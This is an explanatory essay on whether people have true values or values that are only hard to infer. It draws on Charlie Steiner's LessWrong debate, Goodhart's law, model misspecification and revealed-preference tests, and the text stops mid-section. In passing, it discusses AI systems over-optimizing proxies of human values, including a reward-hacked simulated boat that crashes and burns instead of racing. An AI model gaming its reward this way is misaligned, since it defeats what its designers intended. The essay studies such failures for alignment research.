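# Do human preferences lack true values, or are those values only hard to infer?

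## The dispute over whether people have true values

A preference model is a formula or program that predicts or ranks a person's choices. It contains adjustable numbers that represent what the person wants, and researchers tune them until the output matches what the person does. Economists fit such models to purchases and gambles, psychologists to choices in the laboratory, and AI researchers to people's ratings of a machine's answers. Sometimes no setting fits well, or researchers get different numbers from two methods applied to the same person. One explanation is that the person has wants of the kind the numbers represent, but these are hard to infer from behaviour. The rival explanation is that nothing in the person corresponds to the numbers.

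Charlie Steiner and a commenter debated the two explanations in August 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, where Steiner had begun a series of essays on machines that learn human values. Steiner argued that people have no true preference function. The commenter answered that his reasons showed only that such a function would be hard to find. Their exchange depends on a few ideas from economics and machine learning.

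### Preferences, utility functions and parameters

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher and, in practice, picks it when both are available. A utility function represents such comparisons by giving every option a score, with the preferred option scoring higher. An economist who writes down a utility function usually claims only that the person chooses as if maximising it, not that the person has these scores in mind.

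A parametric model fixes the shape of the utility function and leaves a few numbers open. Suppose a woman can spend Saturday at home, do a job for a sure $80, or do a job that pays $200 or nothing on the toss of a coin. Let a day at home score 100, which sets the scale, and let a job score

m × (average pay) − r × (half the gap between best and worst pay).

Here m is her taste for money and r is her dislike of risk. The sure job has an average of 80 and a half-gap of 0, and the coin toss has an average of 100 and a half-gap of 100.

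| m | r | Sure job | Coin toss | Home | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 100 | Home |
| 2 | 0.5 | 160 | 150 | 100 | Sure job |
| 2 | 0.1 | 160 | 190 | 100 | Coin toss |

Each pair of values for m and r is a parameter set. Fitting the model means using the table to work back from a record of her Saturdays to the m and r that would have produced it.

Suppose she takes the sure job when the offers come by letter, but the coin toss when a friend phones with the same offers. No setting of m and r reproduces both choices, because the formula has no term for how she hears about the offers. A setting might still predict her choice on nine Saturdays in ten, which would make it a good parameter set for an employer who only needs to know whether she will turn up. A parameter set is good in this sense if it meets a stated standard for a stated purpose. If she had true values,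 there would also be a single correct setting, and any fitted m and r would be right or wrong depending on whether they matched it.

### Value learning and Goodhart's law

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want from data, since nobody can write it all down. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from the same forum, describes the most ambitious version, which is to infer an explicit utility function from human behaviour and have a machine maximise it. A machine with the right utility function could serve people's ends better than they do, whereas one that copied them could at best match them. To isolate the problem of definition, the essay assumes unlimited computing power and access to any data, including a person's reactions inside simulated worlds with false memories. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a more modest practice. People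 can judge whether an answer is helpful or accurate only by checking it carefully, so the company trains a model to predict their judgments and uses it as a substitute that takes less effort.

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, concerns stand-ins of that kind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote the original version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, which holds that a statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". LessWrong's *Goodhart’s Law* page tells the story of a Soviet factory whose managers turned to making tiny shoes because they were graded on the number they produced. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists less extreme examples, such as using test scores as a measure of education and step counts as a measure of health.

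One mechanism behind Goodhart's law is random measurement error. If an option's measured score is its real worth plus random error, the option with the highest score probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error, and a wider search tends to turn up luckier errors. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the law in systems that learn from rewards, where it predicts that optimizing an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers performance on the true objective.

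All these statements compare the proxy, which Steiner writes as U, with what people really want, which he writes as V. In the factory case, V is easy to identify because anyone can see that tiny shoes are useless. For a machine that has to learn everything a person wants, V would have to be the person's true values.

### Steiner's denial and the commenter's objection

Steiner's argument starts from humans as physical objects, with no utility function written in their brains. To derive one, an observer has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what state of the environment to assume, how to infer wants from that system, what to do when the evidence is inconsistent, and how to extend the result to circumstances the person has never met. Steiner saw no privileged way to make these decisions, and different decisions can produce very different versions of V. His clearest example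 is a reluctant addict. Two observers can agree on all the observations and still disagree about whether the addict wants heroin.

The commenter restated Steiner's thesis as a claim about a family of models that describe humans as agents with beliefs and desires, where the parameters are the particular beliefs and desires. In one sense, no parameter setting can be true, because the models are too simple to describe a human being exactly. (Statisticians call such a family misspecified.) The commenter found that uncontroversial and a little boring. The interesting claim would be that no setting comes even close to predicting a person well, but the commenter said Steiner had given no argument for it. Steiner's five decisions all concern inference, and values can exist even if they are very hard to infer.

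The example of the Saturday worker supports the objection. Whoever fits the model must decide whether the record should include the Saturday when she had a fever, and whether it should cover this year or her whole working life. Different decisions will yield different values of m and r, and the modeler may have no principled way to choose between them, though some pairs may still predict well.

Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the habit of assuming that a human has a utility function and then grading an AI by its distance from that function. He wanted a way to talk about misaligned AI without any such unique standard. The commenter was still puzzled, because Steiner seemed to be calling the framing wrong while giving reasons to think it was too difficult to use. Steiner conceded that he needed to be clearer about his claim, and in August 2022 he announced a thorough rewrite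 of the series. In the current opening, he rejects the commenter's diagnosis. He writes that people do not have a hidden set of values that is merely hard for observers to find, because inferring any values from a human already requires a theory of what to count.

This is more assertion than argument as an answer to the commenter, but the list of decisions gives some support to a different conclusion. Suppose two parameter sets for the Saturday worker both predict nine Saturdays in ten but disagree about r, and no further fact favours either. Then she has good parameter sets but no true one. The commenter's objection doesn't rule this out, because the commenter argues only that good parameter sets exist, not that one of them is uniquely correct.

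The dispute then depends on whether some further fact settles what a person wants. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in the series, Charlie Steiner argues that if knowing the exact state of his brain still leaves room for different inferences about what he wants, the intuition that there is one set of true values can't support a value-learning machine. He adds that several competing accounts of a person can be acceptable models of the same physical system, rather than rival guesses at one hidden truth. If all the facts leave a question unanswered, the question is indeterminate and not just hard. Steiner clearly thinks the brain's exact state does leave room for different inferences, but someone who expects a finished neuroscience to single out one account will disagree.

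A second commenter tried to keep V by making it depend on circumstances. People might prefer apples in one environment and Doritos in another, but this is not a problem if they have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in. Steiner doubted the first condition. A large utility function can be assembled from small local ones, but the smallest must still be derived directly from behaviour. Behaviour is sometimes irrational even within a single setting, so his problem remains at that level.

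The first commenter also argued that Goodhart's law is a stronger warning if it holds even under the generous assumption that a perfect V exists. If pursuing a proxy goes wrong even then, doubts about V are no reason to worry less. Steiner replaces the law with a warning that doesn't assume V, which is that putting pressure on the world to make it extremely good by one interpretation of human values often makes it bad by others.

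### Securing true values by definition

Another way to defend V is to define it using a ranking of possible actions. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, its author responded to the objection that people contradict themselves and so have no true utility function. The author replied that one could, in theory, rank every possible course of action and pick a utility function for which the best one is optimal; such a function exists as long as the ranking does.

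A participant found this definition as obscure as the phrase it was meant to replace, because ranking whole courses of action would involve difficult judgment calls, and anyone making them would worry about getting them wrong by a standard that nobody can describe. The author agreed that "best" was a normative word but maintained that there is, in principle, a best way to make those calls. So the definition defines V only for people who already accept that there is a correct standard of judgment, and a sceptic about true values is unlikely to accept that.

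The same discussion showed why data alone do not supply the standard. A machine meant to do better than people needs some account of when people are mistaken. One participant suggested first learning how a person wants their life to go, then inferring the rest of their values only from lives they would prefer. The author replied that this assumes people may err in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want to live. The participant then admitted to almost certainly being mistaken about how they want to live, too. Any premise about what counts as an error or a real want is a normative assumption, which observation alone does not provide.

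### The disagreement returns

A different critic raised the same objection to Steiner in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems would share human concepts. Steiner wrote that it is easy to say what a given goal requires, but not easy to say what a given human's goal is. His example was a person who wants to survive but still drives. Driving may be a mistake, which the person makes because it is customary and because he has a poor feel for statistics. Or it may not be a mistake, because his goal is more complicated than survival.

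The critic thought there was a fact about what Steiner wanted overall, even if it was hard to predict. Steiner answered that the feeling that such a fact exists is weak evidence compared with a known result, that behaviour cannot single out one combination of a utility function and an account of the person's rationality. The critic replied that this result limits what outsiders can infer about a person's values, not whether those values exist. The critic also objected that it considers only behaviour, when people can learn a good deal from evolution about what humans probably want and might learn more from the brain.

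The critic is right about the logic, as the first commenter was. Steiner responded that evolution is informative only to someone who already knows what evolved creatures tend to want, and that this knowledge rests on earlier acts of interpretation. That is fair, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Thermometer readings also require a theory before they mean anything, and nobody concludes from this that there is no temperature. Steiner's case would be stronger if he showed that equally reasonable interpretations of people's wants still conflict after all the evidence is in, as equally reasonable theories of heat do not.

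The critic's second argument was that if there were no fact about what a person wants, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person, and so no alignment problem. This conclusion does not follow. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner compares inferred values with other inferred values, and an AI whose actions are bad under every reasonable interpretation of a person's values is misaligned. Whether an AI is aligned is indeterminate only when those interpretations disagree about its actions.

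Another commenter on the same essay expected any efficient predictor of human affairs to represent people's values more or less explicitly, since forecasting humans takes little computation when they are treated as goal-seekers. Someone else replied that what people pursue differs from what they profess, and that neither forms a coherent framework that extends far beyond ordinary human circumstances. These claims are compatible, because a set of parameters can forecast next week's shopping very well and still be unusable for a world unlike any that humans have lived in.

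### Doubting the family of models

In an earlier essay on training models of humans, Steiner raised a different worry that is easily confused with his later one. He wrote that the simplest kind of value learning starts with a ready-made model of a human, with one part for beliefs and another for values, and adjusts it until it fits the data. Choosing the model is difficult. A model that assumes people always choose optimally implies that lottery tickets and driving without a seat belt have some intrinsic value. A model that allows for laziness and bias is more realistic, but each allowance adds a way to explain an action without referring to what the person wants, so the data constrain estimates of the person's values less. Steiner had once thought that the right model, trained only to predict people, would learn their values automatically. He had come to suspect that no right model exists,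 because any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict humans in a way quite unlike how humans understand each other.

This doubt is about which formula to use, whereas the commenter of 2021 was asking about the settings of a formula already chosen. If we add a third term, h, to the Saturday formula and let it take any value for each job on each date, the enlarged model matches every Saturday perfectly, including the friend's phone call. It does so whether m is 2, 50 or zero, because h accounts for whatever the other terms don't. Many parameter sets therefore fit the record well, but we can't learn what the woman wants from any of them. So one could accept everything the commenter said about the existence of good parameters and still share Steiner's suspicion about families.

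An obvious remedy is to penalise complexity, so that h stays near zero unless fitting the data requires otherwise. Engineers use such penalties when they train neural networks, which often generalise well despite having far more parameters than the task needs. Steiner thought the idea was worth trying on models of humans but doubted it would be enough. He wanted a model that explained people the way they explain one another, in terms of beliefs and desires. A penalty that favoured such explanations would be so complicated that a machine might have to learn it too, and he did not know what that learning could start from.

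## State which claim is being made and what depends on it

Someone who denies that people have true values, or who replies that those values are only hard to infer, may be making any of four claims. The woman who chooses each Saturday between staying home, a sure job and a coin toss can illustrate all four.

- No parameter set is good enough. Her choices depend so much on who offers the work that no m and r predict them to her employer's standard.
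- Several parameter sets are equally good and nothing selects one. Two pairs with very different values of r both predict nine Saturdays in ten, and no further fact favours either pair.
- One parameter set is best, but the data or the search do not reach it. Her employer has records of only six Saturdays, or his software stops at a poor setting.
- One parameter set predicts well but is not what we mean by her values. A low r predicts that she will take coin tosses, and she does take them, but only because a friend talks her into it, and she regrets it every time.

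People who say that values are merely hard to infer usually mean that a best set of values exists but is out of reach. The other three claims are all taken as denials of true values, but they deny different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

### What Steiner's five decisions support

Steiner listed five decisions that an observer has to make before inferring anyone's values. One is which physical system counts as the person. An observer who treats the woman's fever as part of her fits parameters to a different record of Saturdays than one who treats it as something that happened to her. Both may find parameters that predict their chosen record well. So this decision gives no reason to think that good parameter sets are missing, though it does give a reason to think that there are several if no fact settles whether the fever is part of her.

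The state of the environment is partly an ordinary unknown. If nobody knows whether her car was working on a given Saturday, nobody can tell whether she turned the job down or couldn't get to it. A better record would answer that, so the example supports only the claim that the observer can't find the best parameter set. Extending the results to new circumstances can also involve an ordinary unknown. Two parameter sets may make the same predictions about jobs that pay $200 and different ones about jobs that pay $20,000, and someone could test them by offering her $20,000. But putting her in some circumstances would change her, and the observer would then have to decide whether to count her wants from before or after the change.

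The reluctant addict example depends on how we decide to infer wants from the chosen system, and that decision supports two of the claims. Two methods of inference can tie, predicting the same behaviour but attributing different wants. A method can also predict every dose but leave out the addict's wish to be free of the drug, so that it predicts well without capturing what many people would call his values.

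The remaining item, inconsistent evidence, is the only one that bears much on whether good parameters exist, because no fixed setting could fit frequent reversals. But Steiner did not estimate how often people reverse themselves.

The list is therefore mainly a case for ties, which explains much of the misunderstanding. The commenter was looking for evidence that no parameters come close, and wrote that the list showed only the difficulty of "finding/defining" a good set. These are two different problems. Finding a parameter set takes more data or a better search, but more data won't help define one, because what's missing is a standard that would make any set the right one. Steiner wrote that there was no V, but his reasons supported only the weaker conclusion that there was no unique V, which the commenter had never denied.

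### The full-information test

Steiner's remark about the exact state of his brain suggests a test for all four claims. Suppose we knew every physical fact about the woman, including what she would do in any situation, and had unlimited computing power. If we still couldn't say what she wants, then what she wants is indeterminate, not just hard to infer.

The population of Paris involves both kinds of problem. Census takers miss people, and perfect records of where everyone sleeps would correct the count. But even perfect records wouldn't settle whether to include the suburbs, because that depends on what we mean by Paris. Still, every reasonable boundary gives a population in the millions, so some answers are definitely wrong even though the question is indeterminate.

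For the Saturday worker, full information would show whether any pair of m and r predicts well enough and, if one pair were best, which one. It would not let us choose between pairs that predict equally well in every possible situation, unless something else, such as the state of her brain, favoured one of them. It could show whether a good predictor is also an account of her values only if we define values. If we define them as whatever she would endorse on reflection, the complete record would contain the answer, provided that all ways of reflecting lead her to the same conclusion.

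*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defends the view that values are definite but hidden. It takes values to be psychological facts and defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. A function V(o) gives this valuation for every outcome o the person cares about. People can communicate only part of V to a machine, which has to predict the rest. This is hard because human values don't seem to reduce to simple principles such as maximising pleasure. On this account, full information would be enough to determine V, because a perfect simulation of the person could show how they would judge each outcome.

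But an encounter has to happen in some particular way. The Saturday worker judges the coin toss one way when she reads about it in a letter and another way when her friend phones, so "how she would judge it" could refer to either judgment. A defender can reply that a coin toss offered by letter and one offered by a friend are different outcomes, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* does describe most human values as highly contextual. That reply saves the definition, but the more of the circumstances we include in each outcome, the less we can learn from V about what she wants from the work itself.

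A narrower form of the test, which assumes complete knowledge of behaviour but of nothing else, has a mathematical answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, from an agent's behaviour. It separates two problems. First, behaviour is ambiguous because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even a perfect record would not distinguish them. Second, the assumed link between reward and behaviour may be wrong, for example because the observer assumes that people ignore risk when they don't. The ambiguity looks like the tie in Steiner's argument, but facts about the brain might still distinguish the reward functions, as his later critic suggested.

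Nobody can run the full version of the test, but researchers can add information and check whether estimates converge. If two methods' estimates of r get closer as the data cover more Saturdays, the methods probably disagreed because r was hard to infer. If the estimates stay apart while both methods keep predicting well, a tie becomes more likely, though a new kind of evidence could still break it.

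### Why a best fit can be a bad fit

Complete information would also settle whether a good parameter set exists. This is harder to see with ordinary data, because fitting almost always produces an answer, even when no good one exists. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Classical theory assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the process that produced the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked what happens when no setting does. He credited the earlier statisticians Berk and Huber with first considering whether the estimates still converge on anything.

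They do, under fairly mild conditions. The relevant measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a set of possible choices x is

D = Σ g(x) log [ g(x) / f(x) ],

where g(x) is the real probability of a choice and f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to it. D is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, explains the result in a few lines. The average log-probability that the model gives to the data approaches a constant minus D. The parameters that make a very large body of data most probable are therefore the ones that make D smallest. As Shalizi, in *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, puts the point in his review of White's later book on the subject, the estimates converge to the best approximation to the truth instead of to the truth.

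The best approximation can be useless. Suppose the woman takes the coin toss 90% of the time when her friend phones and 10% of the time when the offer comes by letter, and a crude model has a single parameter p, the probability that she takes it on any Saturday. If half the offers come by phone, the fit converges to p = 0.5, which is wrong about every Saturday and predicts no better than a guess. If three offers in four come by phone, it converges to 0.7 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). After ten thousand Saturdays the estimate would barely move, and an analyst might mistake that stability for evidence that p describes her. But p is higher in the second case only because the friend phones more often. The woman's dispositions are the same in both. White warned that the limit may or may not be right for the parameters a researcher cares about, and that standard statistical tests are invalid when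 the model is misspecified.

The best fit may not be unique. The theorem in the lecture notes requires D to have a single lowest point. If two settings reach the same minimum, more Saturdays of data won't distinguish between them. There may also be no finite best fit. If she always does what a model ranks highest, and the model has a parameter for how reliably she does so, the fit keeps improving as that parameter increases.

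*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes a more troubling case in the training of language models. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. In the paper's example, three possible answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model has one adjustable number, α, and for small changes it can represent only rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, fitting makes α positive, because the first answer is better than the third. But a positive α also wrongly ranks the first answer above the second, and the trained model earns a lower average reward than before. Unlimited data drawn from the true rewards wouldn't help if the mix of comparisons stayed the same.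 If nearly all the comparisons were instead between the second answer and the third, fitting would make α negative and rank the best answer first.

True rewards exist in this example because Gopalan and colleagues put them there. So a family of models can have no good parameter set even when the person has definite wants. The family may be unable to represent those wants, and a larger family might do better. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) distinguishes several possible causes. The right parameters may lie outside the range the modeller allows, the data may come from a distribution with a different form, or the rule that links preferences to choices may be wrong. The common Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. No scores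 can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Widening the range of permitted scores wouldn't fix that, though a wider range might be enough when the only problem is that the right parameters lie outside it.

### How much of a shortfall counts against existence

A poor fit may therefore mean that the family of models has no good member, or that it has one and the fitting failed to find it. To help separate these explanations, Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a fitted model's shortfall from the best possible predictor into three parts. Approximation error is the loss from restricting ourselves to one family of models. Estimation error is the further loss from fitting to a finite sample. Optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it finds the best fit to that sample.

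Suppose someone measured all of this for the Saturday worker by scoring each predictor on many new Saturdays. The figures here are invented.

| Predictor | Correct | Gap | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 80% | | |
| Best m and r | 75% | 5 points | Approximation |
| Best fit to the finite data | 71% | 4 points | Estimation |
| What the software found | 66% | 5 points | Optimisation |

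Only 5 of the 14 missing points come from the formula, but her employer sees only the 66% and might conclude that the formula doesn't suit her. The other 9 come from estimation and optimisation error. More Saturdays would tend to shrink the estimation error, and a longer search or a fresh starting point might shrink the optimisation error. Only the 5 points from the formula count against the existence of good parameters. If he needs a predictor that is right 70% of the time, this family contains a good parameter set that he hasn't found, but if he needs 78%, it contains none.

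The remaining 20 points, between the best possible predictor and perfection, are harder to interpret because they may reflect either real randomness in her choices or information the predictor lacked. If the record noted whether each offer came by phone, the best possible predictor's accuracy might rise to 88% while that of the best m and r stayed at 75%, since the formula can't take this into account. The approximation error would then be 13 points instead of 5, although the woman hadn't changed. A small approximation error is therefore reassuring only if the predictor had access to whatever influences her.

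A percentage should also be compared with a baseline. If she stays home on 70% of Saturdays, a predictor that always answers "home" is right 70% of the time. The best m and r gain only five of the ten points available above that, and the software's choice does worse than always answering "home". Anyone who judged the formula by the software's result would conclude that it was worthless, when it is modestly useful.

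A more elaborate formula usually has less approximation error but more estimation error, because the employer has to estimate more parameters from the same Saturdays. Bottou and Bousquet describe this as the usual tradeoff in small-scale problems, where examples are scarce, and show that a different tradeoff applies when computing time is scarce. The employer's problem is small-scale, since a record of one woman's weekends yields only about fifty examples a year. He may do better with a formula he knows is too simple than with one that could describe her exactly.

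*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same three errors to argue that trained AI systems almost surely fail to satisfy the objective their developers specified. It treats all three as non-negative and holds that none is ever zero in practice. But optimisation error can be negative when we score it on new cases. A search that stops early can miss the best fit to its sample and still predict new Saturdays better, because it has picked up fewer of the sample's accidents. The paper's conclusion that some gap nearly always remains is plausible. For human preferences, though, it amounts to what the commenter called uncontroversial and boring, that no parameters describe a person perfectly, and the size of the gap matters more.

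None of these errors reveals a tie between parameter sets. Two sets that disagree about her dislike of risk could both be right on 75% of Saturdays, and the table would look the same. Closing every gap would not turn a predictor into an account of her values either. Maier and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, in which the stated objective is only a proxy for what the developer intended. A formula that predicted her choice every Saturday would fully meet the objective of predicting her choices, even if she regretted half of them.

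### What to do with several acceptable models

The four claims require different work. If the best parameters are out of reach, the employer should collect data and improve his software. If none are good enough, he needs another formula. If the predictions are good but aren't her values, he needs an account of when her choices are mistakes, which is a normative assumption. For some purposes, the difference between inferred and real values doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate point out that a machine built to imitate someone doesn't have to infer the person's real intentions, as long as the intentions it does infer help it imitate them. The difference matters much more for a machine that is supposed to act on the person's behalf.

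Ties are harder to deal with because neither data nor a better formula removes them. Steiner argued that a machine should respond differently to ties and to ignorance. He thought that if exactly one of ten models is true and we don't know which, we should update our confidence in each model on the evidence, weight the score it gives each option by that confidence, and choose the option with the highest average. If there is no one true model, we no longer have this reason to average. We could then give more weight to the models that score an option lowest, or mark an option down when the models disagree about it.

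His example was a machine that uses ten models of his tastes to plan the optimal meal. Nine of the models rate a strange meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate a familiar meal 6. If the machine averages the scores with equal weights, it serves the strange meal, which averages 101.8 ((9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10). If it compares the meals by their lowest scores instead, it serves the familiar one.

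The contrast is too sharp, because someone who believes in true values but is uncertain what they are can also be cautious. A score of 1,000 out of 10 is good evidence that a model has broken down, so someone who believes in one true model should give this one less weight. The familiar meal has the higher average score once the tenth model's weight falls below about 0.4%. If the machine searched through many meals to find this one, it was also likely to find a meal that some model badly overrated, just as the highest of many noisy measurements is probably too high.

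The two positions lead to different decisions if the tenth model passes every check and still deserves a weight of one in ten. Someone who believes in true values should then serve the strange meal, because there is a 10% chance that it is wonderful. Steiner denies that there is such a chance. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says that the notion of a human preference stops working in the strange situations where models of our preferences disagree, and that no indescribably good world is waiting there. The largest practical consequence of the dispute is probably how much we could lose by being cautious, which is very little if he is right and nearly everything worth having if he is wrong.

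Indeterminacy removes one argument for averaging, but it doesn't give a reason for caution, because a person with ten acceptable models could still average them as a fair compromise. Steiner's caution comes from a preference about how others should model him. He doesn't want one way of modelling him to produce an extremely happy verdict while other reasonable ways produce confusion. Many people would probably share this preference, but a machine would have to infer it, like any other, from what they say and do.

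Another, more technical problem is that scores from different models may not be comparable. If we divide all of the tenth model's scores by 100, its scores for the two meals become 10 and 0.06, but it ranks every pair of meals as before. If it assumes that Steiner always takes the meal it ranks highest, it also makes the same predictions.

| Rule | Original scores | Tenth model divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
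| Highest average | Strange meal (101.8 to 6) | Familiar meal (5.4 to 2.8) |
| Best lowest score | Familiar meal (6 to 2) | Strange meal (2 to 0.06) |
| Most models in favour | Familiar meal (9 to 1) | Familiar meal (9 to 1) |

The results of averaging and caution both reverse, although neither Steiner nor his predicted choices have changed. Counting models still gives the same result because it ignores the size of the scores, but that means it also ignores a model that predicts the familiar meal will poison him. Models that allow for random choice fix a unit, since larger differences in score mean more consistent choices. But consistency isn't the same as strength of desire. Someone may choose the slightly nearer of two identical shops every time and care very little which one he visits. Steiner acknowledged that comparing preferences across models is an open problem, and *Goodhart: Endgame*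 lists a version of it among his unsolved questions. Until someone solves it, neither the average nor the lowest score has a clear meaning.

Caution also requires a safe alternative. Steiner wanted a machine to stay within situations where our preferences are valid, much as engineers use Newtonian mechanics only at speeds well below that of light. One way to find the boundary is to look for where many similar models start to differ on what we want, even if they still predict the same behavior. In the discussion of *Goodhart: Endgame*, a reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people will want advanced AI to invent new technologies. A rule to avoid unfamiliar options would then not help the machine choose.

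### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner called the ordinary version of Goodhart's law Absolute Goodhart and his replacement for it Relative Goodhart. Relative Goodhart replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values, and the true values with other reasonable models, especially those that seem obvious when people discuss the matter. The mechanism of random error carries over easily, because the option that scores highest under one model is likely to be overrated compared with its scores under the others.

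The two versions agree on easy problems. If engineers train a simulated boat to win races and it ends up crashing and on fire, that is a failure under every reasonable model of what they wanted. The versions differ when the failure lies in how a machine handles a conflict between preferences. Steiner likes dancing and the taste of sugar. A machine that kept him at home eating sugar forever would satisfy one of these preferences very well, but he thinks he obviously shouldn't live that way. Relative Goodhart counts this as a failure to balance the two preferences as he would want, without assuming that he has an exact exchange rate between dancing and sugar.

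Steiner considered it a great advantage that we can examine all the models in the comparison, whereas nobody can examine V. This is only partly convincing, because someone still has to decide which models are reasonable. If every conceivable model counted, every action would be terrible according to some model, and the law would forbid everything. Steiner allowed that the choice can be somewhat arbitrary and hoped to guide it by people's preferences about how others model them. A machine has to infer those preferences using some initial model, which can affect its conclusions, and Steiner accepted this circularity. A defender of true values can fairly answer that "reasonable" has replaced V as the unknown standard, though agreeing on a range of models does seem easier than agreeing on one.

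None of this removes the original warning. The commenter had compared Goodhart's law to an impossibility result, which is stronger when its assumptions favor the other side. The existence of true values is one such assumption, so denying it only takes away something that favored the other side. The commenter concluded that this makes the difficulty worse, or at least different.

"Different" is easier to defend. The proof no longer applies, because it measures failure by a drop in V, and without V there is no drop. The conflict between models under pressure remains. One part of the difficulty may even ease. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner writes that a machine no longer has to hit the vanishingly small target of our true values, only to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that observers could reasonably attribute to us.

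## Test whether any ranking fits the choices

When one formula fits a person's choices badly, another might fit better, and nobody can try them all. But if the person has divided a budget between goods at various prices, economists can check whether any utility function could have produced those choices. If the choices fail the check, no formula that ranks those goods can fit them exactly, whatever its parameters.

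The check relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's purchases show what they prefer. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another must like the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the other and spent the change on more goods. This assumes that more is better. Without an assumption like this, any record of purchases would pass the check, since someone indifferent to everything might buy anything.

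### The test step by step

Suppose a shopper buys two goods on two days. The prices are 1 and 2 on the first day, and 2 and 1 on the second.

| Day | Prices | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On each day she could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over. A utility function that fits both choices would have to score (2, 4) above (4, 2) and also (4, 2) above (2, 4), which is impossible. If she made a mistake, it was buying more of whichever good was more expensive.

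To test a longer record, an analyst calculates what every bundle the shopper bought would have cost at each day's prices. For each day, he draws an arrow from the bundle she bought to every other bundle that would have cost no more than she spent, and he marks the arrow as strict if the other bundle would have cost less than she spent. The record fails if any path along the arrows returns to its starting point and includes a strict arrow. This can happen even when no two purchases conflict directly, because the path may run through three or more bundles. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that no such path exist.

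Now suppose she had bought (4, 3) on the first day and (3, 4) on the second. Each bundle costs 10 on the day she buys it, but the other would have cost 11. She could not afford the alternative on either day, so there are no arrows and the record passes.

No utility function fits a record with a strict cycle. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of this kind has no strict cycle, some utility function fits it exactly, meaning that each purchase scores at least as high as anything else the shopper could afford. At least one such function has no jumps, rises with the amount of each good and favours mixtures over extremes. This holds whenever budget lines are straight, so purchases like these could never show that a shopper's utility function lacks those properties.

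Usually many functions fit the same choices. The consistent shopper's two purchases fit the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. They also fit −(x^−1.41 + y^−1.41). If the prices change to 1 and 3 and she has 10 to spend, the first function predicts that she will buy only the cheap good, 10 units of it, while the second predicts about 3.4 units of the cheap good and 2.2 of the other. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, note that such functions need not be rescaled versions of one another. Passing the test therefore supports the claim that a good parameter set exists in some family, but does not show whether there is a single best one.

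### How large a violation is

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and one slip in a hundred purchases can cause a failure. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. To compute it, we assume the shopper had only a fraction e of each budget when we work out what else she could have afforded. The index is the largest e at which the strict cycles disappear. At e = 0.9, the inconsistent shopper has 9 to spend and the other bundle costs 8, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, she has exactly 8, so the arrows are no longer strict, the contradiction disappears, and her index is 0.8.

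A common reading is that she wastes up to 20% of her budget. A trader could buy (2, 4) at the second day's prices for 8 and sell it to her at the first day's prices for 10, then buy (4, 2) at the first day's prices for 8 and sell it to her at the second day's prices for 10. He would make 4 out of the 20 she spends.

A single large violation can lower the index more than many small ones do. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. Suppose the shopper still buys (2, 4) on the first day but spends 14 on (6, 2) on the second. On the first day, (6, 2) would have cost exactly the 10 she spent, so even the smallest cut in her budget removes that arrow and breaks the cycle. GARP still fails, because she bought (6, 2) on the second day when (2, 4) would have cost only 8. Another measure is the size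 of the largest set of purchases that are consistent with one another, though it can take a lot of computation on long records.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran the test on 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the population. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a randomly drawn budget line, so the accounts worked like two goods whose prices changed from round to round. At the end, a computer picked one round and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the participant was paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

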